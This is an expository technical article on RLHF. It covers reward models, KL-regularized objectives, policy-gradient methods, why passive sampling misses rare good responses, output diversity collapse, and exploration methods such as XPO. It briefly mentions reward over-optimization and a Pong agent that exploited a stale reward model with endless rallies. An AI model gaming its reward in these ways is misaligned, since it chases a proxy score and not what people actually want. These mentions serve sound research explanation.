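# Exploration and long-horizon credit assignment in reinforcement learning from human feedback

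## How RLHF scores single responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", along with fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

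Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own actions, and it has two long-standing problems. The first is exploration, which means trying actions of uncertain value in order to learn from the results. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years cannot know whether the train is quicker until she rides it. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions caused a result. A gardener who changes a plant's soil, watering and position in the same month does not know which change to repeat if the plant then flowers. How hard these problems are for a language model depends on what is scored and where the episode ends. An episode is everything that happens between the prompt and the end of scoring. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes one response and receives one score, and then the episode ends.

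### One round of training

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. It generates a response by sampling tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time according to its probabilities, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A compares light to waves on a pond, response B recites a formula for scattering, and a labeller prefers A.

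The reward model turns choices like this into numbers. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links two scores to the chance of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a labeller prefers either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average −log P over the choices that labellers made. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them, and the scores have no natural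 zero.

Most later work started from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The reward model's score, which the rest of the training tries to raise, is therefore a rather noisy estimate of what people want.

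Next comes the reinforcement learning. The policy samples responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to increase this quantity:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here E is an average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy samples. The reference policy, π₀, is the model as it was before RLHF. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than π₀ to produce a response. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so a response that has become a thousand times likelier than under the reference policy loses about 0.14 points. They added the penalty to limit over-optimization,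 in which a policy produces text that scores highly with the reward model but that people would not prefer.

The basic update is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b(x)

R(x, y) is the score after the KL penalty. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes response y more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the response scored than a baseline expectation b(x). The update makes the response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

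The formula comes from differentiating the average reward for one prompt, which is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible responses. The derivative contains ∇π(y | x), which equals π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), so the gradient can be written as an average over the policy's responses and estimated by sampling them. (R also depends on the parameters through the penalty, but the extra term averages to zero.) Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change this average. Probabilities add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, and so is the baseline times that average.

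The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, and the baseline is their mean of 2, the advantages are +1 and −1, so one update makes A more likely and B less likely. Without a baseline, both responses would have positive weight, so the update would push both up, and A would come out ahead only over many samples. A response that the policy never samples adds nothing to the estimate, however good it is.

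### A separate score, then the end of the episode

People who speak of "single-response feedback" usually run two facts together.

The reward model scores each response separately. Labellers do compare responses, but their comparisons are used to fit the reward model r(x, y), which takes only one response y at a time. Some algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt, but the reward model still scores each one separately, and the algorithm compares the scores afterwards by subtraction. The score therefore cannot reflect how a response relates to the others, so ten good answers get no extra reward for being varied rather than nearly identical.

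An RLHF episode ends after one response. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. The prompt may contain an earlier conversation (chat made up 8.4% of the prompts in one of the InstructGPT datasets), but those earlier turns are fixed text. As Lambert points out, the response also has no influence on which prompt comes next.

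When a policy answers a vague request with a clarifying question, the benefit comes one turn later, when the user explains and the policy can give a better answer. In the bandit set-up that later turn never happens, so the score can reflect a labeller's prediction of the benefit but not the actual outcome. A clarifying question may still score well, because the guidelines that Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers for their final evaluations list asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. But labellers can predict only so much. The same team at first asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, then stopped asking because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

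Neither fact implies the other. A judge could compare two responses directly in an episode that still ended after one turn. Or a reward model could give one score to a whole conversation of many turns, treated as a single episode, without comparing it to another. Preferences between conversations, which a later section covers, work similarly.

RLHF began with long episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A clip held 25 timesteps in the Atari games and between 15 and 60 in the robot tasks. The reward model assigned a number to each timestep, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the sums for the two clips. Each choice therefore gave information about individual timesteps,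 and the agent learned to maximize predicted reward over periods far longer than any clip.

The labellers considered a much shorter time horizon than the agent. For Atari, they were instructed to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened on screen. The reinforcement-learning algorithm had to work out which early moves led to good moments later. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips, and found that these would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame.

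Exploration was already difficult. In the driving game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so an agent trained on the game's true score learned slowly. Labellers tended to reward any movement towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback did better. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), kept the preferences over stretches of play and added expert demonstrations, which let agents learn games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

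Language-model work replaced the clip with the response. Ouyang and colleagues credit their method to Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who used it for continuing text in a given style and for summarizing. The single-response episode suits such tasks because they involve no further exchange. A summary, for example, is finished once the model has written it. InstructGPT used the same episode for all kinds of requests, including chat, where users reply to the model's responses.

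### One action or a thousand

In the contextual-bandit view, the whole response is one action. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes the other common view, in which each token is an action. The prompt is the initial state, and each later state is the previous state with the policy's chosen token appended. These transitions are deterministic and known in advance, whereas a robot's next state is uncertain, for example because its foot may slip.

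The horizon is the number of actions in an episode that can receive credit for a reward, and it depends on whether an action is a token or a turn. A turn is one response together with the user message or tool output it answers. Claims that RLHF has a "short" or "long" horizon often differ only in which of these they count. InstructGPT responses could run to about 1,000 tokens, so the horizon was up to about 1,000 in tokens and exactly one in turns.

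Describing the response token by token does not produce feedback on tokens. The reward model still gives one score, at the end, and every earlier token receives zero. The algebra makes the point exactly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is all the text before it. Put this sum into the policy gradient and the advantage A multiplies every term equally. Suppose the good answer about the sky contains one false sentence saying that the sky reflects the sea. If the answer as a whole scores above the baseline, the update makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest. Sun lists the question of how to assign credit to tokens, or to parts of a response, among the things that RLHF still has to improve.

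Two quantities do vary from token to token in many implementations: the KL penalty and the output of a value function. Developers can compute the KL penalty at each position, but it measures departure from the reference policy, not quality. The value function is an extra model that predicts the final score from the text so far, and subtracting its predictions gives each token its own advantage. The predictions are still estimates of the same single score, which the value function has to learn from other whole responses. A later section examines how well they divide that score among tokens.

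RLHF usually omits the discount factor for a related reason. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the reward, so earlier rewards count for more. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots. If a response of 500 tokens gets one score at the end, a discount of 0.99 gives the first token less than 1% of that score and the last token all of it. This weighting doesn't suit writing, because the opening of an answer often determines how good the rest can be. Ouyang and colleagues therefore applied no discount, which is the same as setting γ to 1, and Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations do likewise. Cutting the horizon to one token would be even more drastic, because only the final token would receive any of the score and training would not adjust the choice of earlier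 tokens. Lambert adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents that call tools and browse the web, since their actions are separate decisions with separate consequences.

### Who samples, and against what baseline

The algorithms in common use are proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO, named after the early policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). All four optimize roughly the objective given above. The differences that matter for exploration and credit assignment are what generates the responses, how many there are per prompt, and what each score is compared against.

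| Method | Who writes the responses | Responses per prompt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The policy, during training | One is enough | A value function's prediction at each token |
| RLOO | The policy, during training | Two or more | Average score of the other responses |
| GRPO | The policy, during training | A group, often a large one | Average score of the group |
| DPO | Usually other models or an earlier policy, before training | One preferred, one rejected | None |

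Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, whose distinctive feature is a limit on each update. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (20% for InstructGPT) in the direction given by its advantage, that token stops contributing to the update until the policy samples new responses. They ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses per prompt over the entire run. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, was 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Exploration was therefore passive, meaning that new behaviour came only from the policy's ordinary random sampling.

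RLOO and GRPO do not use a value function, and they give every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and an automatic check gives 1 to the single correct answer and 0 to the others. Under RLOO, the correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.14. Under GRPO, the advantages are about 2.6 and −0.4, so GRPO gives a rare success more weight. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero under both methods, and the policy learns nothing from the scores.

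DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. For the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, the reward of a response equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels. Minimizing the resulting loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The drawback is that the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, regardless of what it would write itself.

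Reward models can similarly become outdated. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Ouyang and colleagues' method allows repeated rounds of comparisons and training, but most of their comparisons came from models fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

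Researchers often measure how much a policy could gain from repeated sampling with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent, a policy that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a pass@10 of about 65%. A policy that solves it in 1% of attempts has a pass@8 of under 8%, so a group method that samples eight responses at a time would have no success to learn from in more than nine in ten groups.

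## Why the policy misses good responses it rarely samples

A policy learns nothing from a response it never samples, and very little from one it samples rarely. The amount it learns from a rare response depends on how the language model turns logits into probabilities.

### Probability times advantage

Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible responses, and the policy holds one adjustable number for each, called a logit and written zᵢ. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

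π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When the policy samples response y, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to zᵢ is 1 − π(i) if y is response i, and −π(i) if it is any other. The policy gradient multiplies this derivative by the advantage A(y). Averaging over everything the policy might sample gives

E[change in zᵢ] ∝ π(i) A(i) − π(i) Σᵧ π(y) A(y)

If the baseline is the policy's average reward, the advantages average to zero, so the last sum is zero. The expected change to a response's logit is then its probability times its advantage, π(i) A(i).

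Suppose a user writes that a spreadsheet shows the wrong total. Under strategy A, the policy rewrites the formula. Under B, it also explains the change. Under C, it points out that some cells contain text instead of numbers, which is the real cause. Training is just starting, so the policy still equals the reference policy and the KL penalty is zero. The average reward is 0.51.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
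|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.00904 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.6 | +0.090 | +0.00899 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | +0.490 | +0.00005 |

C's advantage is more than five times B's, but B's logit rises about 183 times faster. If training followed these averages exactly, in small steps and without a KL penalty, B would gradually replace A. Because B's logit would grow much more than C's, C's probability would fall to about a third of its starting value by the time B's reached 99%, making the best strategy harder to find.

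Real training uses sampled responses rather than averages, so the policy might sample C early by luck. With a step size of 1, a single sample of C would raise its probability only from 0.01% to about 0.024%, and the policy would still choose A 86% of the time.

Penalising a poor response also raises the probability of the most likely one. When a sampled response has a negative advantage, the update lowers its logit and raises every other response's logit in proportion to that response's current probability. If the policy sampled a fourth, useless strategy, the update would raise A's logit 9,000 times as much as C's. Probability taken from unlikely responses therefore goes mostly to the response that already dominates. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the "squeezing effect" in *SPS* and argue that it limits exploration in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

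### An optimum that sampling may not reach

Slow learning about C would matter less if the KL penalty made C undesirable anyway. The objective from the previous section has an exact solution, which shows whether it does. For one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) call π\* the Gibbs policy in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*.

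With β = 0.05, the multipliers for A, B and C are e¹⁰, e¹² and e²⁰. The optimal policy puts about 23% of its probability on A, 19% on B and 57% on C, for an average reward of 0.81. The best policy that uses only A and B averages about 0.55. The optimal probability of C changes sharply with the weight β, from 1.3% at β = 0.1 to more than 99.9% at β = 0.02.

None of this helps the policy find C, so the objective may give most of the probability to a response that the policy never samples. In 1,000 single samples from the starting policy, the chance of drawing C at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the policy instead writes 16 responses at each of 1,000 visits to the prompt, the chance rises to about 80%. Group sampling helps mostly by drawing more responses, since 16,000 single samples would give the same 80% chance. As Huo and colleagues point out, taking several samples per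 prompt does not change the distribution they come from.

A language model shares parameters across prompts and responses instead of keeping a separate logit for each response to each prompt, so learning to check for text in spreadsheet cells on one prompt can make the check more likely on others. In the InstructGPT run, with about eight responses per prompt, a one-in-10,000 response had a chance of under 0.1% of appearing for any particular prompt. But a general strategy that was equally rare on every prompt would appear about 26 times in the run's 256,000 episodes. Whether those appearances together make the strategy more likely depends on how well the model generalizes from one to the next. Sharing parameters helps less when the good response depends on something peculiar to its prompt.

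### Failures and ties

A commuter who tries the train may arrive late that day, but what she learns can improve every later journey. The RLHF objective counts only the score of each response, so it leaves out the value of what the policy can learn from trying it.

Suppose a new strategy has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1.0 on every prompt of a certain kind, and otherwise earns 0.2 on all of them. Its expected reward is 0.28, while the usual strategy earns 0.5, so testing it once lowers expected reward by 0.22. If 1,000 such prompts remain and one test reveals the strategy's value, the test also has an expected future gain of about 50, from a 10% chance of earning an extra 0.5 on each of the other 999 prompts. The objective includes the immediate loss but not the future gain. If the test fails, the response gets a negative advantage, however much a person could have learned from it.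 Some methods, described in a later section, add a bonus for uncertainty to compensate.

When every response in a group gets the same score, RLOO and GRPO give each one an advantage of zero. The scores then provide no gradient, even if one failed proof has a single wrong step and another is nonsense. When rewards are simply right or wrong, Huo and colleagues write GRPO's objective with a factor equal to the standard deviation of the group's scores. This factor is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.33 when one in eight is, and zero when all or none are.

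Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, but when they nearly tie, GRPO can amplify the reward model's errors. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if the scores differ only because of those errors, the resulting advantages are as large as those from real differences in quality.

### A worst case for passive exploration

The spreadsheet example uses convenient numbers and a known reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about learning from new preferences. The result concerns online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, collects a preference between them, adds it to the data and refits the policy. Its exploration is passive, as in InstructGPT.

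Their Proposition 2.1 shows that online DPO can fail even with one prompt and two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which every policy online DPO produces, for as many as ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, can fall at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of the KL-regularized objective. The probability of this failure does not shrink as β decreases.

The proof gives the good response a reward of 1 and the ordinary response a reward of 1/2. The reference policy produces the good response with probability ε = exp(−c/β), where c is a constant of at most 1/8. In any round, the chance that at least one of the two samples is the good response is at most 2ε. If neither is, the labeller compares the ordinary response with itself. DPO's loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so the label carries no information. Xie and colleagues let the algorithm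 choose between only two policies, the reference policy and the optimum. While the data cannot separate them, the algorithm may keep the reference policy, and the next round then has the same odds. Over 1/(2ε) rounds, the good response has roughly a one-in-three chance of never appearing.

The KL-regularized optimum can give high probability to a response that the reference policy rarely produces. If one response's reward is higher than another's by Δ, the optimum multiplies the ratio of their reference probabilities by exp(Δ/β). A response with reference probability of only exp(−Δ/β) can therefore have about half of the probability under the optimum, but it takes about exp(Δ/β) samples from the reference policy to find it once. Lowering β lets the optimum favor even rarer responses, and the number of samples needed to find them grows exponentially in 1/β.

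On-policy sampling, in which the policy being trained writes the responses, can still miss good responses when the policy lacks coverage, meaning it gives them too little probability to begin with. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the current policy is still the reference policy, so new samples have the same gap as the old ones. Researchers often attribute DPO's weaker results to its fixed data and recommend on-policy sampling, but Xie and colleagues describe their result as a separate failure that occurs "in spite of on-policy sampling".

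The proposition describes a worst case, in which the algorithm has only two policies to choose from and resolves ties in favour of the bad one. A language model that generalizes from related prompts might do better. The result is also weak unless β is small. It rules out success for only about six rounds at β = 0.05, but for about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

### When greedy sampling is enough

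The title of Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seems to contradict all this. Their algorithm adds no exploration bonus. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and a labeller picks the better one. It then finds the reward function that best fits all the choices so far and adopts the Gibbs policy for that estimate. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses the estimate without adjusting it, although the policy still samples responses at random.

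Wu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable value of the regularized objective over T rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prove that regret grows no faster than

exp(1/β) × d × log(N T / δ)

up to a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension, d, measures roughly how long new responses can keep surprising a learner that has already seen many others. In T, the bound grows only logarithmically, whereas the usual guarantees without a KL penalty grow with the square root of T.

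The proof depends on the KL penalty limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β) relative to the reference policy. The reference policy therefore already gives some probability, though perhaps very little, to every response the optimal policy can produce, so sampling from it eventually provides the needed evidence. Wu and colleagues also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly.

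The same dependence appears when all the comparisons come from a fixed dataset. The number of comparisons needed grows with exp(2/β)/β and with a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio, over all pairs of responses, between how often the reference policy would produce a pair and how often the dataset contains it. It can be very large if the dataset almost never includes some pair.

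The two results are compatible because Xie and colleagues show how badly passive sampling can do as β shrinks with the number of rounds fixed, while Wu and colleagues show that regret grows slowly over rounds with β fixed. Both results contain an exponential in 1/β. Wu and colleagues ran all their simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, where the factor exp(1/β) is 2.7, and greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods with a bonus. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy's regret, including the KL penalty, is at most 2 per round, so the guarantee adds almost nothing to that limit until there have been hundreds of millions of rounds.

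Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the exponential factor from the bound for greedy sampling. Wang and colleagues have since removed the eluder dimension from the bound, but a factor of exp(2/β) remains. They conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than an uncertainty bonus when the KL penalty is strong, but a worse one as the penalty weakens. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for such a bonus that grows only linearly in 1/β, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) obtains linear growth for preference feedback. These are all upper bounds on regret, so they do not prove that greedy sampling does worse in any given case.

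A bonus also has drawbacks. Ji and colleagues' bound grows with the number of possible actions, which for a language model is the number of possible responses. To be useful at that scale, a method has to learn about many responses from each one it tries.

Ordinary RLHF also differs in practice from the setting of these theorems. A learner that can compute the Gibbs policy exactly will start sampling C as soon as its reward estimate for C is high enough, even if no labeller has ever seen C. With PPO, the reward model may already give C a score of 1.0, but the score has no effect until the policy samples C. Ordinary RLHF therefore has to find good responses once so that people can judge them, and again so that the policy can learn from the reward model.

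### Narrower output after training

Passive exploration depends on variety in the policy's samples, and training after pretraining tends to reduce that variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after each stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The average distance between responses, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in the final Think model, which reasons before answering, and 0.11 in the Instruct model, which answers directly. The effective number of different responses among the 16, a related measure, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

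The stages contributed very unequally. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Model | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training removed a substantial share of the diversity in the Instruct model but very little in the Think model, where fine-tuning on examples from two teacher models had already removed most of it. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average. RLHF alone therefore doesn't explain uniform output, at least for Olmo 3. Diversity lost during fine-tuning still matters for RLHF, because the fine-tuned model is usually the reference policy. If fine-tuning makes a good response ten times rarer, the policy needs ten times as many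 samples to find it.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, so most of the loss there was in the variety of correct responses. On short programming problems, 38% remained. In story writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a model judge rated the trained models' stories above the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. All the samples came from a temperature of 0.6 with the least likely tokens cut off, so the figures describe typical output better than the rare responses that exploration needs.

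*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. It also reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the human text it should match, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

Part of the narrowing follows from the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who barely cares which of two synonyms appears in a sentence. If people choose the first word 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model assigns it a reward about 0.2 higher. If the reference policy uses both words equally and the KL coefficient β is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first word by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and so uses it 98% of the time. Perfect exploration would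 not change this, because the optimal policy is already narrow.

The way training proceeds can narrow output further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the expected score of final outputs leads to collapse even after careful tuning. One possible mechanism is that a response's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If two equally good responses have probabilities of 9% and 1%, the first one's logit initially rises nine times as fast, so the ratio between their probabilities grows, whereas the KL-regularized optimum would keep it at nine to one.

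### What more responses per prompt bought

If the policy misses good responses because it rarely samples them, sampling more responses per prompt should help. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?* by training GLM4-9B with PPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. They increased the batch size in proportion so that every run made the same number of updates.

Most of the gain came from increasing the responses per prompt from one to four. Further increases helped less, and performance on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, fell significantly at 16. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages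 were 53.5 and 53.6. Hou and colleagues recommended four or eight responses as a good balance between performance and compute.

The gains may come early and then plateau because extra samples mainly uncover moderately rare responses. Going from one sample to 16 raises the chance of seeing a one-in-ten response from 10% to 81%. For a one-in-10,000 response, the chance rises from 0.01% to only 0.16%. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because larger groups also meant larger batches and less noisy estimates.

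Another result from Hou and colleagues suggests a problem other than exploration. Using the reward model to choose the best of N responses, without training the policy further, improved results on reasoning tasks considerably more than PPO training with N responses per prompt did. The policy was already producing better answers, and the reward model could often recognize them, but training did not make the policy produce them reliably. They suspect errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training algorithm.

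More prompts did not solve the problem either. With over 200,000 prompts, the reward rose throughout training, while test results improved quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance even dropped when the share of newly collected prompts in use rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that the likely reason is a shortage of high-quality prompts.

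## Methods that make preference training explore

Drawing more samples from the same policy soon stops producing new behaviour. Several research groups have instead changed what the policy tries or what earns it a reward. Some of their methods collect comparisons whose outcome the learner cannot yet predict, in order to learn more about the reward. Others reward novelty (text or actions unlike what the policy has already produced) or variety among several responses to one prompt.

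In the language-model experiments described here, no person labelled responses during training. In the experiments on preferences, a reward model or a similar preference model replaced human labellers. The experiments on mathematics and on agents, which carry out tasks in software or simulated homes, used verifiable rewards.

### Optimism about untried responses

Xie and colleagues, who proved that online DPO can miss a good response for exponentially many rounds, also propose a remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO). Each round has three steps:

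1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference policy writes another, ỹ.
2. A labeller chooses between them, and the pair joins the pairs from all earlier rounds.
3. The learner picks the next policy by minimizing the sum

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

The second part, the exploration term, is the sum of the log-probabilities of all responses generated so far by the reference policy, weighted by α. Minimizing it makes those responses less likely and others more likely. The DPO loss limits which responses gain probability, because it rises if the policy favours responses that labellers have rejected.

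The term is a form of optimism, a standard rule for exploration under which a learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that its data still allow. If that view is right, the reward is high. If it is wrong, the learner gets evidence that corrects it. The link to XPO comes from the formula for the optimal policy π\*, solved for Z(x). For every response y,

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

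The left side is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. Replacing π\* on the right with another policy gives the attainable value that policy implies. The reward of ỹ and its reference probability are fixed, so a policy that makes ỹ less likely implies a higher value.

In the spreadsheet example with β = 0.05, the best policy that uses only strategies A and B gives A a probability of 55%, which implies an attainable value of 0.525. The true optimum also uses the rare strategy C and gives A a probability of 23%, which implies an attainable value of 0.567. If both policies fit the labels so far equally well, XPO's term favours the one that uses C, and the next round will probably sample C.

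XPO also avoids failure in the two-response worst case that Xie and colleagues built for online DPO, where the labels may not distinguish the reference policy from the optimal one. XPO's exploration term favours the optimal policy because that policy gives the ordinary response less probability.

In general, XPO is guaranteed to come within ε of the best achievable value after a number of rounds that grows roughly as C log|Π| / ε². Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C measures how well the best single sampling distribution could cover the responses of all of them. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 because an even coin flip between the responses covers every policy. Passive methods depend instead on the reference policy's coverage, which can be exponentially worse as β shrinks.

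This result is weaker in practice for two reasons. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which Xie and colleagues consider unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss, which they expect to become harder as β gets smaller, which is also when exploration matters most.

In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model choosing between two responses to each prompt. The final model scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a model judges chat responses. The same procedure without the exploration term scored 27.3% and 24.9%. They warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points, so gains of about 2 points could be chance.

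### The choice of opponent

An optimistic policy determines which responses the learner tries. But a preference label gives information only about the difference between two responses, so the learner also has to choose what to compare them with. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that existing optimistic methods can choose this comparison badly.

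One such method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), draws both responses from the current policy and measures optimism by the possible gain over a fixed benchmark policy. Li and Yan consider an example with one good response and two equally poor ones, where the benchmark mostly gives the good one. If the good response is not drawn in the first round, there is no data on how much worse the poor ones are. The optimistic objective then puts nearly all the probability on the poor responses. The labeller compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about the good response, so the next round goes the same way. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

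XPO avoids this failure by always drawing one response from the reference policy, but that response can be too weak to make a useful comparison. In Li and Yan's other example, the reference policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of R and R − 2. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the labels do not show which of them is better. The policy can then split its probability between the rare responses for a very long time. For R = 10 and a sufficiently lopsided reference policy, the proof covers about 11,000 rounds. It guarantees only a small shortfall, of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64. The result is also compatible with XPO's guarantee, which already contains a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

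Li and Yan's remedy is to let the opponent improve by comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the previous policy in each round. The optimistic term measures possible gains over that previous policy, so the label provides evidence about the same difference that made the new response look promising. They prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times factors polynomial in the other quantities. At β = 0.02 the exponent is about 0.505, close to the usual 0.5.

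This theoretical result covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. Its bound grows with the number of responses, which is extremely large for a language model. Li and Yan leave the extension to many prompts to future work.

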